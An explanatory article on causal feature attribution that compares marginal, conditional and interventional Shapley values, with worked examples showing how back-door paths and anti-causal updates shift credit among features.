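# Back-door paths and anti-causal effects in feature attribution

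## What does it mean to credit a feature, and what is a back-door path?

Feature attribution methods explain a model's prediction by dividing it among the features, the measured variables that went into it. Suppose a lender's model puts one applicant's risk of default at 20 percent, when the average applicant's risk is 8 percent. An attribution might assign 7 points of the 12-point gap to existing debt, 6 to a short credit history and minus 1 to income. An engineer might use this split to debug the model, and the lender might use it to justify a refusal. Researchers also read such splits as findings about the world, but whether that is justified depends on what a feature's share measures.

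An attribution can divide up the model's output f(x), the number a program computes from the feature values x. It can also divide up the outcome Y, the real-world quantity the model predicts, which here is whether the applicant defaults. The real mechanism that produces the features and the outcome is called the data-generating process. A model can predict well without resembling that mechanism, so a feature's credit for f(x) can differ from its credit for Y.

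### The Shapley value

One of the most popular ways to split credit among features comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing a team's winnings among players whose contributions overlap. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the rule applies to predictions. The calculation starts with no feature values known, so the expected prediction is the average prediction. It then fills in the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected prediction. The order matters because a feature that duplicates an earlier one may add nothing, so the Shapley value averages each feature's credit over every possible order.

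Call the set of features already filled in a coalition, S. Call the rule that gives each coalition its expected prediction (or expected outcome) the value function, v(S). The Shapley value of feature i is then

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where N is the full set of n features and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each one-feature coalition 1/6 and the two-feature coalition 1/3. With two features the formula shrinks to

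φ_1 = ½ ( v({1}) − v({}) ) + ½ ( v({1, 2}) − v({2}) )

which averages what feature 1 adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second.

Shapley values add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Two features that contribute equally to every coalition receive equal credit, and a feature that never changes v receives none. The Shapley formula is the only one that satisfies these properties and a linearity condition. But a feature that the model f ignores can still change v, and so receive credit, depending on how v fills in the missing features.

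### Three value functions

A model needs a value for every input, so when only the coalition's values are known, the other features' values must be filled in. The three standard value functions differ only in where those filled-in values come from. Here x_S denotes the coalition's values and X_rest the features outside it.

- The marginal value function is v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The remaining features keep their ordinary joint distribution, as though the coalition's values carried no information about them.
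- The conditional value function is v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The remaining features follow the distribution they have among cases where the coalition's features happen to take these values.
- The interventional value function is v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The remaining features follow the distribution they would have if someone set the coalition's features to these values in the world.

The resulting attributions are marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values. Replacing the model's output with the outcome in the third definition, so that v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], gives do-Shapley values. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) uses these to explain real processes as well as models.

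The word "interventional" can refer to two kinds of intervention. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) and some software use it for the marginal function, which makes sense if intervening means changing one input to the program and leaving the others as they were. Causal Shapley values concern an intervention in the world, where changing one feature may change others. Researchers disagree about which an explanation should use, and the answer depends largely on what the explanation is for.

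*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always match. The model f(x1, x2) = x1 returns the first and ignores the second. When both features are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so there is a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

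| Features known | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only where feature 2 alone is known. Under the marginal function, feature 1 still has a 50% chance of being 1. Under the conditional function, it is certain to be 1, because the features always match. The marginal Shapley value of feature 2 is ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0, so feature 1 gets the full 0.5. The conditional Shapley value of feature 2 is ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, so feature 2 gets half the credit even though the model never uses it, and feature 1 gets the other 0.25.

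The table has no interventional column because its entries would depend on the causal relationship between the features, which two columns of matching zeros and ones do not determine. If feature 1 causes feature 2, or if a third variable causes both, then setting feature 2 to 1 leaves feature 1 equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the missing entry is 0.5. If feature 2 causes feature 1, the entry is 1.

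All three value functions agree when the features are independent and none of them affects another, because observing or setting the features in the coalition then doesn't change the distribution of the rest. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with an ideal model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. In their example, ε measures how much more often the features match than they would by chance. For the input (0, 0), the marginal and conditional Shapley values are both −(1 − ε)/4 for each feature. If the first feature causes the second, the causal Shapley values are −1/4 for the first and ε/2 − 1/4 for the second. At ε = 0.4, the marginal and conditional values are −0.15 for each feature, while the causal values are −0.25 and −0.05. At ε = 0, all of these values are −0.25.

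### Causal graphs and interventions

Predicting the effect of setting a feature requires a description of what causes what. A causal graph is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) interprets such a graph as a set of mechanisms in which each variable is a function of its direct causes, called its parents, and a random disturbance. A variable's descendants are all the variables it affects, directly or through other variables.

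The strong claims in a graph are its missing arrows. In Pearl's opening example, farmers fumigate soil to kill eelworms and so raise their oat yields. His graph has no arrow from the eelworms present before treatment to the yield, so he is asserting that those worms harm the crop only through conditions after the treatment.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function that normally determines X with the fixed value x. On the graph, this removes every arrow into X and leaves the others in place. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, contrast this with conditioning, which selects the cases where X = x without changing the system. Their example is ice cream sales and violent crime, which both rise in hot weather. Conditioning on low sales means looking only at days when little ice cream was sold. Those days are mostly cold, so they have less crime.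 Intervening to lower sales, for example by closing every ice cream shop, cuts the arrow from temperature to sales but doesn't change the weather, so crime stays the same.

### Chains, forks and colliders

A path in a causal graph is any route from one variable to another along the arrows, whichever way they point. Open paths make two variables statistically dependent. Whether a path is open depends on which way its arrows point at each variable in the middle, and on which of those variables the analyst conditions on.

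| Pattern | Without conditioning on M | Conditioning on M |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: A → M → B | Open | Blocked |
| Fork: A ← M → B | Open | Blocked |
| Collider: A → M ← B | Blocked | Open |

In a chain, M is a mediator, a variable through which A affects B. If smoking caused lung cancer only through tar in the lungs, then among people with the same amount of tar, knowing whether they smoked would not help predict their cancer risk. In a fork, M is a common cause of A and B. For example, temperature affects both ice cream sales and crime, and the association between them disappears among days of equal temperature. If A is a feature and B is the outcome, the common cause M is a confounder.

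Colliders behave the opposite way. For example, suppose a car fails to start whenever its battery is dead or its tank is empty, and each fault is present on one day in ten, independently of the other. Checking the fuel on a random day gives no information about the battery. But on a morning when the car will not start, the chance of a dead battery is 0.1/0.19, or about 53 percent. Finding the tank empty lowers that chance to 10 percent, and finding it full raises it to 100 percent. The faults become dependent, despite having no causal connection, because we are looking only at mornings when the car failed to start.

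Conditioning on a descendant of a collider, such as the tow truck in the driveway, can also open the path. One blocking variable is enough to block a longer path. If every path between two variables is blocked, then by Pearl's rules they are independent given the variables the analyst has conditioned on.

### Back-door paths and how to block them

A back-door path is a path between a feature X and the outcome Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X. Pearl chose the name because such a path enters X from behind, through its causes. An open back-door path makes X and Y dependent even if X has no effect on Y. The simplest kind has a single common cause, as in ice cream ← temperature → crime. Back-door paths are unrelated to backdoor attacks on machine-learning models, in which someone plants a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

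To measure the effect of X on Y, an analyst has to block the back-door paths between them without disturbing the paths that run forward from X. Under the back-door criterion, a set of variables Z is sufficient if it contains no descendant of X and blocks every back-door path between X and Y.

The criterion can be met without measuring the original common cause. In an example from *The Effects of Interventions*, socioeconomic status affects both whether patients take a drug and how much they weigh, and weight affects recovery. The back-door path is drug ← status → weight → recovery. The study did not record status, but conditioning on weight is enough because weight is on the path and is not an effect of the drug.

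The ban on descendants has two purposes. One is to protect mediators. If the drug works by lowering blood pressure, comparing patients who ended the study with equal blood pressure hides that effect. The other is to keep colliders closed, since a descendant of X may be a collider, and conditioning on it would open a path that was blocked. Variables that X does not affect can also be colliders, and sometimes the analyst has to condition on them anyway. Suppose Z affects X and Y, E affects X and Z, and A affects Z and Y. Conditioning on Z blocks the fork X ← Z → Y but opens X ← E → Z ← A → Y. Leaving Z out keeps the fork open, so the analyst has to include Z and also E or A.

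Once Z satisfies the criterion, the effect of setting X follows from ordinary observational data through the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The formula takes the probability of the outcome at X = x within each group z, then averages these probabilities, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. An effect is identifiable if it can be calculated from observational data and the graph, whether by this formula or another method.

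Each group should be weighted by P(z), its share of all cases. It is easy to use P(z | x) by mistake, which is the group's share among the cases where X = x. The drug trial in *The Effects of Interventions* shows the problem. It has 700 patients, 357 men and 343 women, and sex affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. Among men, 93 percent recover with the drug and 87 percent without it. Among women, the figures are 73 and 69 percent, so the drug helps both groups. But only 87 of the 350 patients who took the drug were men, compared with 270 of the 350 who did not, so weighting by P(z | x) would give men's higher recovery rates much less weight in the average for the drug than in the average for no drug.

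| Weights | Recovery with drug | Recovery without drug |
|---|---|---|
| P(z), share of each sex among all patients | 83.2% | 78.2% |
| P(z given x), share of each sex among those who took (or did not take) it | 78% | 83% |

The drug raises recovery by five points with the first set of weights, but seems to lower it by about as much with the second. The apparent drop arises because most of the people who took the drug were women, who recover less often whether or not they take it.

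Giving everyone the drug would not change anyone's sex, so the treated population would still be 51 percent men. The intervention removes the arrow from sex to drug-taking, so having received the drug no longer indicates anything about a patient's sex. It does not change how recovery depends on sex and the drug together, so P(y | x, z) can be taken directly from the data. P(z | x) describes who took the drug without the intervention. Using it as the weight would restore the dependence that the intervention removed, and the sum would become P(y | x), the observed recovery rate.

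The marginal and conditional value functions differ by the same substitution. The marginal value function averages f(x_S, x_rest) with weights P(x_rest), so it has the form of an adjustment formula in which all the remaining features serve as Z. The conditional value function uses the weights P(x_rest | x_S) instead. Janzing and colleagues point out that this change turns an intervention into an observation. Marginal Shapley values measure effects in the world only if the model matches the true expected outcome and the remaining features satisfy the back-door criterion, which they fail to do if any of them is a mediator.

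### Two senses of "anti-causal"

The literature uses "anti-causal" in two senses that are easy to confuse. The older sense describes a prediction task. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) defines anticausal prediction as predicting a cause from its effect, as in recognising handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, the intention produces a hand movement, and the movement produces the image. A classifier then infers the intended 7 from the image. Diagnosing a disease from test results also means predicting a cause from its effects. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applies this distinction to language tasks. Predicting the label that a human annotator will give a text goes from cause to effect, while inferring the unseen prompt behind a text goes from effect to cause. Some tasks, such as machine translation, typically mix both kinds of data.

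In the newer sense, used by Parafita and colleagues, an effect is anti-causal when observing a feature changes the expected values of that feature's own causes and the feature gets credit for the change. This can happen even when the task is to predict an outcome from its causes. Their example is a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority, all causes of salary. Learning that an employee has a degree changes the best guess about their age, even though granting someone a degree does not make them older.

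## Why does observing a feature give it credit that setting it would not?

The salary example that Parafita and colleagues use to illustrate anti-causal effects is small enough to work out completely. It has four variables, each 0 or 1. A is 1 for an older employee, E for one with a degree, S for one in a senior position and Y for one with a high salary. Age affects education and seniority, education affects seniority, and education and seniority affect salary. Age has no arrow of its own to salary, so it matters only through education and seniority. Parafita and colleagues attach these invented probabilities to the graph:

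- P(A = 1) = 0.25
- P(E = 1 | a) = 0.25 + 0.5a
- P(S = 1 | a, e) = 0.1 + 0.25a + 0.5e
- P(Y = 1 | e, s) = 0.1 + 0.5e + 0.3s

A younger employee without a degree therefore has a 10 percent chance of a senior position. A degree adds 50 percentage points to that chance, and being older adds 25. We can illustrate this with a firm of 1,600 people that matches the probabilities exactly.

| Group | Employees | In senior positions |
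|---|---|---|
| Older, degree | 300 | 255 |
| Older, no degree | 100 | 35 |
| Younger, degree | 300 | 180 |
| Younger, no degree | 900 | 90 |
| Everyone | 1,600 | 560 |

Across the firm, 37.5 percent of employees have a degree, 35 percent are senior and 39.25 percent have a high salary. The model to explain, f(e, s) = 0.1 + 0.5e + 0.3s, gives the true probability of a high salary. Because the model is exact and there are no hidden common causes, causal Shapley values of its output equal do-Shapley values of the outcome. Attributions can therefore differ only because they use different value functions.

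### Granting a degree and learning of one

Suppose the coalition contains only education, with E = 1. The model also needs a value for seniority, which depends on age. An older graduate is senior with probability 0.85, so the expected prediction is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.855. A younger graduate is senior with probability 0.6, which gives 0.78. The coalition's value is a weighted average of 0.855 and 0.78, with the weights still to be chosen.

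If the firm gave everyone a degree, it would still have 400 older employees and 1,200 younger ones. The interventional value is

0.25 × 0.855 + 0.75 × 0.78 = 0.799

If an analyst instead learns that some employee has a degree, that employee is one of the 600 existing graduates, and 300 of those are older. The conditional value is

0.5 × 0.855 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.8175

The conditional value is higher by 0.01875, which is the anti-causal effect. This difference arises because half of the graduates are older, compared with a quarter of all employees, and older graduates are more often senior.

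The two weightings differ by a single factor in the joint distribution. As the Oxford lecture notes *Causal Inference* explain, the distribution over a causal graph is a product with one factor per variable, namely that variable's probability given its direct causes. For the three features here,

P(a, e, s) = P(a) × P(e | a) × P(s | a, e)

Setting E deletes the factor P(e | a), because age no longer affects who has a degree. Observing E keeps that factor and divides by P(e), so each age group's weight is multiplied by P(e | a) / P(e). At E = 1 this ratio is 0.75/0.375 = 2 for older employees and 0.25/0.375 = 2/3 for younger ones. The observation therefore raises the weight on older employees from 0.25 to 0.5 and cuts the weight on younger employees from 0.75 to 0.5.

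The same deletion works for a coalition of any size. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, proposed do-Shapley values and gave a formula for the case in which no common cause is hidden. Writing pa_j for the direct causes of feature j, it amounts to

E[Y | do(x_S)] = Σ_{x_rest} E[Y | x_S, x_rest] × Π_{j ∉ S} P(x_j | pa_j)

The sum runs over all values of the features outside the coalition. The product has one factor for each of those features and none for the features in the coalition.

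### How an anti-causal update opens a back-door path

Parafita and colleagues object that conditional Shapley values can introduce anti-causal effects and cannot block back-door paths. In the degree example, both objections describe the same process. The back-door path from education to salary is E ← A → S → Y. Its first step goes from E to A, against the arrow, so the employee's expected age is revised because of their degree. This is an anti-causal update. The revised age then changes the expected salary through the rest of the path.

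Observing the degree raises the probability of being older by 0.25, being older raises the probability of seniority by 0.25, and seniority raises the probability of a high salary by 0.3. Multiplying these increases along the path gives an error of 0.01875, which is the whole gap between observing the degree and setting it.

Every back-door path begins with an arrow into the observed feature. Observing the feature can therefore change the expected outcome along such a path only by first changing what we expect of one of the feature's causes, measured or not. So any false credit that comes through a back-door path starts with an anti-causal update.

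An anti-causal update does not always distort the value function. Suppose the analyst knows that an employee has a degree and is senior. Of the firm's 435 senior graduates, 255 are older, so the probability of being older is 59 percent. If the firm had set both features, the probability would have stayed at 25 percent. The expected salary is 0.9 in both cases, because age affects salary only through education and seniority, which are already known. An anti-causal update distorts the value function only when the cause has a path to the outcome that does not pass through the coalition.

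Adding the cause to the coalition also removes the problem. If the analyst already knows that the employee is older, learning about the degree cannot change the expected age, so observing the degree and setting it both give 0.855.

### Seniority as evidence of a degree

The gap is much larger for seniority. If the firm promoted everyone, 37.5 percent of employees would still have degrees, and the expected salary would be 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.5875. But 77.7 percent of the employees who are already senior have degrees (435 of 560), so the expected salary after observing S = 1 is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.777 = 0.788.

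This gap of 0.2 is more than ten times the gap for education. Education strongly affects both seniority and salary, so a senior position is good evidence of a degree, and the degree raises the expected salary directly. There are two back-door paths this time, S ← E → Y and S ← A → E → Y. Education is the confounder on the shorter path, and it is also the cause whose probability changes when we observe seniority.

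As a forecast, 0.788 is correct. Someone who picks a senior employee at random and bets on a high salary will win 78.8 percent of the time. The number is wrong only when someone takes it as an estimate of what a promotion would achieve.

### All eight coalitions

For an older, senior employee with a degree (A = E = S = 1), the prediction is 0.9. The average prediction is 0.3925, which leaves 0.5075 to divide among the three features. Parafita and colleagues estimated the attributions by simulation, using 30 runs with 1,000 background cases each. With so few variables, the exact values are easy to calculate.

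| Features known | Marginal v | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3925 | 0.3925 | 0.3925 |
| Age | 0.3925 | 0.6925 | 0.6925 |
| Education | 0.7050 | 0.8175 | 0.7988 |
| Seniority | 0.5875 | 0.7884 | 0.5875 |
| Age, education | 0.7050 | 0.8550 | 0.8550 |
| Age, seniority | 0.5875 | 0.8397 | 0.7750 |
| Education, seniority | 0.9000 | 0.9000 | 0.9000 |
| All three | 0.9000 | 0.9000 | 0.9000 |

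The conditional function matches the interventional one on five of the eight coalitions, although Parafita and colleagues say it matches on half. The empty and full coalitions match trivially. Age alone matches because nothing in the graph causes age, so it has no back-door path. Age with education matches because knowing age blocks the back-door path from education. Education with seniority matches because the model's output depends only on those two features.

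The three mismatches are education alone, seniority alone, and age with seniority. In the last case, knowing age blocks S ← A → E → Y but leaves S ← E → Y open. 75 percent of older employees have degrees, compared with 88 percent of older employees who are senior.

The marginal function matches the interventional one on four coalitions: the empty one, seniority alone, education with seniority, and all three features. It is wrong whenever a known feature, age or education, affects an unknown one.

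For seniority, the Shapley calculation is as follows.

| Already known | Weight | Marginal | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0.195 | 0.396 | 0.195 |
| Age | 1/6 | 0.195 | 0.147 | 0.083 |
| Education | 1/6 | 0.195 | 0.083 | 0.101 |
| Age and education | 1/3 | 0.195 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Shapley value | | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.111 |

Doing the same for age and education completes the attributions.

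| | Age | Education | Seniority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | 0 | 0.3125 | 0.195 | 0.5075 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.115 | 0.207 | 0.185 | 0.5075 |
| do-Shapley values | 0.141 | 0.256 | 0.111 | 0.5075 |

Education gets a lower Shapley value under the conditional function than under the interventional one, even though observing a degree gives a higher value than granting one, because Shapley values divide a fixed total among the features. When education enters first, its back-door path adds 0.01875, and a third of that, about 0.006, goes into its Shapley value. But in the orders where seniority enters before education, observing seniority has already raised the expected education, so the degree itself adds less. This lowers education's Shapley value by about 0.055. Education's net loss is 0.049 and age loses another 0.026, and seniority gains both amounts.

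We therefore can't tell from one inflated coalition value which features will get too much credit, because that depends on how the errors in all the coalitions combine.

Parafita and colleagues observe that conditional values are closer than marginal values to the do-Shapley values in this example. This is true of all three features for the older employee, but not for everyone. One exception is a younger employee who also has a degree and a senior position (A = 0 and E = S = 1), for whom the prediction is again 0.9.

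| | Age | Education | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | 0 | 0.3125 | 0.195 |
| Conditional Shapley values | −0.049 | 0.297 | 0.259 |
| do-Shapley values | −0.047 | 0.394 | 0.161 |

Here the conditional values are nearly correct for age but less accurate than the marginal values for both education and seniority. The absolute errors sum to 0.197 for the conditional values and 0.163 for the marginal values. Only a quarter of younger employees have degrees, but two thirds of younger senior employees do, so observing a younger employee's seniority greatly changes their expected education.

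Errors like these can also change which feature looks most important. Jung and colleagues simulated an outcome equal to 3V1 + 0.4V2 + V3 plus noise, in which V1 and V3 both affect V2. They measured how well different estimates ranked the features compared with the true do-Shapley values, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Conditional Shapley values scored −0.74, while their own estimator of do-Shapley values scored 0.8. In a variant where the features did not affect each other, conditional Shapley values scored 0.52. Each simulation had only three features, so one or two swaps in the ranking can change the correlation a lot, and its sign is more informative than its exact value.

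### Why marginal values give seniority too much

The marginal function never updates age because of a degree, or education because of a promotion, so it makes no anti-causal errors. It still assigns 0.195 to the older employee's seniority, compared with a do-Shapley value of 0.111. Parafita and colleagues attribute this difference to not controlling for the back-door paths S ← E → Y and S ← A → E → Y.

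The coalition values don't support that explanation. If a back-door path were distorting the credit for seniority, the distortion should appear when seniority is the only known feature, because both paths are then open. But in that coalition the marginal and interventional values are both exactly 0.5875, because the marginal function leaves education at its ordinary 37.5 percent, as promoting everyone would.

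The gap comes from the coalitions in which age or education is already known. Seniority adds 0.3 times the difference between 1 and its expected value so far. That expected value starts at 0.35, so learning that the employee is senior adds 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. Under the interventional function, setting A = 1 first raises expected seniority to 0.725, so seniority adds only 0.083. Setting E = 1 first raises it to 0.6625, leaving 0.101, and setting both raises it to 0.85, leaving 0.045. The marginal function keeps expected seniority at 0.35, so seniority adds the full 0.195 in every coalition.

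The marginal function gives age and education no credit for having produced the seniority. The missing effects run forward along the arrows, through seniority as a mediator, so adjusting for confounders would not lower the 0.195. Letting the features already in the coalition change the ones they affect would repair the attribution.

Heskes and colleagues measure this by splitting what a feature adds into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the prediction when the feature takes its value and the distribution of the remaining features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change in the prediction when that distribution changes as a result. Marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects by construction. For the older employee, the split is as follows.

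| | Marginal (all direct) | do-Shapley, direct | do-Shapley, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 | 0 | 0.141 |
| Education | 0.3125 | 0.219 | 0.0375 |
| Seniority | 0.195 | 0.111 | 0 |

About 35 percent of the do-Shapley credit is indirect, and most of that indirect credit goes to age. The marginal value of age is zero for every employee, because the model doesn't use age once it has education and seniority. Heskes and colleagues object to marginal values because a root cause, such as a genetic marker, can have large effects and still receive no credit.

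Describing marginal values as the result of "forcing" a feature can mislead when features affect each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, interprets the marginal function as how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to take a given value, assuming that people can intervene on the features independently. In the salary example, forcing E = 1 without letting seniority respond gives 0.705, whereas granting the degrees and letting seniority respond gives 0.799. Jung and colleagues state that, given access to the model, marginal values match do-Shapley values if the features do not causally affect each other.

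### Which changes should count

The salary example suggests a rule for classifying cases where learning one feature changes the expected value of a second feature outside the coalition. The change is legitimate if the second feature lies downstream of the first, since setting the first would produce it too. The change is anti-causal if the second feature lies upstream, and confounded if the two only share a cause.

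The table below gives one case of each. For the confounded case, suppose that degrees no longer helped people get promoted, so that P(S = 1 | a) = 0.1 + 0.25a. Education and seniority would then be related only through age.

| Known feature | Other feature | Usual probability | After setting | After observing | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Degree | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Legitimate |
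| Degree | Older | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Anti-causal |
| Degree | Senior, with no effect of degrees on promotion | 0.1625 | 0.1625 | 0.225 | Confounded |

The confounded change starts with an anti-causal one, from education back to age. Observing the degree makes it more likely that the employee is older, and therefore more likely that they are senior. Removing the arrow from education to seniority leaves the path E ← A → S → Y intact, so the excess in expected salary is still 0.01875.

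*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives another example with an upstream feature. In its chain X → M → Y, a model predicts M as the average of X and Y. When only Y = 1 is known, the model uses the expected value of X, which is upstream of Y. Setting Y leaves that expected value at 0.5, so the prediction is 0.75. Observing Y raises the expected value to 0.778 and the prediction to 0.889. Once X is known, Y adds nothing whether it is set or observed, so its Shapley value is half of what it adds when it comes first. The Shapley value is therefore 0.125 with setting and about 0.19 with observing.

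Heskes and colleagues use obesity and sleep apnea, as predictors of hours of sleep, to illustrate features that only share a cause. Suppose a genetic predisposition causes both conditions and neither affects the other. Setting a person's obesity would then leave the distribution of apnea unchanged. If the model uses only apnea, obesity should receive no credit, but its conditional Shapley value is nonzero whenever observing obesity changes the expected apnea. Jung and colleagues treat such credit as a violation of a property they call causal irrelevance, which requires that a variable receive no credit if it never affects the outcome, whatever else has been set.

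Conditional Shapley values cannot follow the rule, because they depend only on the joint distribution of the features and the model. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows what they do instead for a linear model β0 + β1x1 + β2x2. The features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional Shapley value of feature 1 is

φ_1 = β1x1 + (ρ/2)(β2x1 − β1x2)

If the model ignores feature 1 (β1 = 0), the feature still gets credit of (ρ/2)β2x1. For a given correlation ρ, this credit is the same whether feature 1 causes feature 2, feature 2 causes feature 1, or a third variable causes both.

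Rozenfeld also shows that, with two features, conditional Shapley values are the average of two other attributions. One treats feature 1 as upstream and always enters it first, and the other does the same for feature 2. He concludes that conditioning acts as if correlated features caused each other. For age and education, it combines a real effect of age on education with an imaginary effect of education on age. The criticism that conditioning invents effects applies only to the imaginary one, because when age alone is known, the conditional value in the salary example equals the interventional value.

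The rule has to be applied to each path separately, because two features can be related in more than one way. In the original example, education affects seniority, and the two also share a cause. Observing a degree raises the probability of seniority from 0.35 to 0.725, while granting one raises it to 0.6625. Of the 0.375 increase, 0.3125 is legitimate and 0.0625 is confounded. Holding seniority fixed to remove the confounded part would also remove the legitimate part.

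A change can also have several sources when the coalition has several members. For the older employee, knowing age and seniority raises the probability of a degree from 0.375 to 0.879. Age accounts for the rise to 0.75, which is legitimate because education is downstream of age. The rest is anti-causal because it comes from observing seniority, which education helps to cause. Observing a common effect of two previously unrelated features, called a collider, can even link them by opening a path between them.

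## What happens to the credit when the arrow between two features is reversed?

Conditional Shapley values do not depend on the direction of the arrows between features. To show how much this matters, Heskes and colleagues compared four causal models that share the same joint distribution of two features and the same prediction model. The causal models differ only in why the features are related, so any difference in the attributions must come from the causal graph.

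Both features have a mean of zero, and when X1 = x1 the expected value of X2 is αx1. The prediction is f = βx2, so it doesn't depend on X1. We use α = 0.5, β = 10, x1 = 4 and x2 = 6. In the first causal model, X1 is a score for the season, X2 is the day's temperature in degrees above the yearly average, and f is the predicted number of bike rentals above the average. Days with a season score of 4 average 2 degrees above the yearly average. This day is 6 degrees above it, so the model predicts 60 extra rentals.

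| Causal model | Arrows between the features | Example | Expected X2 after observing X1 = 4 | Expected X2 after setting X1 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | X1 → X2 | Season affects temperature, which affects bike rentals | 2 | 2 |
| Fork | X1 ← X2 | Season (now X2) affects temperature (now X1) and hotel occupancy | 2 | 0 |
| Confounder | X1 ← Z → X2 | A genetic predisposition causes obesity (X1) and sleep apnea (X2), and apnea affects hours of sleep | 2 | 0 |
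| Cycle | X1 ⇄ X2 | Obesity and sleep apnea worsen each other, and apnea affects hours of sleep | 2 | 2 |

### Three ways to divide the credit

With neither feature known, the expected prediction is 0. Once X2 is known it is 60, whether or not X1 is known too. The only value left to settle is v({1}), which is 10 times the expected X2. The Shapley formula for two features then gives

φ_1 = ½ ( v({1}) − 0 ) + ½ ( 60 − 60 ) = ½ v({1})

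φ_2 = ½ ( 60 − 0 ) + ½ ( 60 − v({1}) ) = 60 − ½ v({1})

If knowing X1 leaves the expected X2 at 0, then X1 gets 0 and X2 gets 60. If knowing X1 raises the expected X2 to 2, then v({1}) = 20, so X1 gets 10 and X2 gets 50 when we average over both orders. If we always add X1 first instead, X1 gets the full 20 and X2 gets the remaining 40.

| Pattern | Credit for X1 | Credit for X2 | In the example |
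|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 0 | βx2 | 0 and 60 |
| Evenly split | ½αβx1 | βx2 − ½αβx1 | 10 and 50 |
| Root cause | αβx1 | βx2 − αβx1 | 20 and 40 |

The even split divides the 20 rentals that the model would predict from the season alone, not the full 60. In each causal model, every kind of Shapley value that Heskes and colleagues consider produces one of these three patterns. The credits for X1 and X2 under the three kinds defined so far are as follows.

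| Causal model | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0, 60 | 10, 50 | 10, 50 |
| Fork | 0, 60 | 10, 50 | 0, 60 |
| Confounder | 0, 60 | 10, 50 | 0, 60 |
| Cycle | 0, 60 | 10, 50 | 10, 50 |

The conditional column never changes, so in the fork, temperature gets credit for hotel occupancy even though the model uses only the season and a heatwave cannot change the season. The same happens to obesity in the confounder model. Causal Shapley values remove this credit of 10 in both cases and keep it in the chain, where the season does change the temperature. Reversing one arrow therefore moves credit for 10 rentals, although the data and the model stay the same.

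The credit in the cycle row is the least certain. Ordinary causal graphs exclude loops. Heskes and colleagues treat the cycle as a process that has settled into equilibrium, and they assume that holding X1 at 4 gives X2 the same distribution as it has among cases where X1 happens to be 4. This assumption fails for some feedback loops. Suppose each feature equals 0.27 times the other plus independent noise of equal size. The data would still show α = 0.5, because the association combines the influence in both directions. But holding X1 at 4 would raise the expected X2 to only about 1.1, and the credit for X1 would be about 5 instead of 10.

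Marginal and conditional Shapley values can also be seen as special cases of causal ones. Heskes and colleagues prove that causal values equal marginal ones when hidden common causes explain all the dependence among the features, and equal conditional ones when mutual influence at equilibrium explains all of it. An analyst who uses either method to describe causes in the world therefore makes a strong assumption about the causal graph, even without drawing one.

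### Direct and indirect effects

The salary example already split credit into direct effects, where the other features keep their distribution, and indirect effects, where they respond. Suppose the features in S have been set and the analyst now sets feature i. Writing X_rest for all the other features, the two effects are

direct = E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(x_S) ] − E[ f(X) | do(x_S) ]

indirect = E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(x_S, x_i) ] − E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(x_S) ]

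Averaging each effect over the orders splits the Shapley value into two parts.

In the chain, the season has no direct effect because the model doesn't use it. Its indirect effect comes from raising the expected temperature by 2 degrees, which adds 20 rentals. This happens only when the season comes first, so the season's average indirect effect is 10 rentals. Temperature has a direct effect of 60 rentals when it comes first. When it comes second, the season has already accounted for 2 of the 6 degrees, so temperature's direct effect is 40, and the average is 50.

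For marginal values, the two terms of the second formula are identical and cancel, so no indirect part remains. Heskes and colleagues connect this to norm theory, a psychological theory that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. The normal temperature is the yearly average year-round under the marginal function, but depends on the season under the causal function once the season is known.

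Conditional values can be split the same way, by observing features instead of setting them, but the "indirect effect" may then not be an effect. In the fork, temperature's entire credit of 10 would be labeled an indirect effect.

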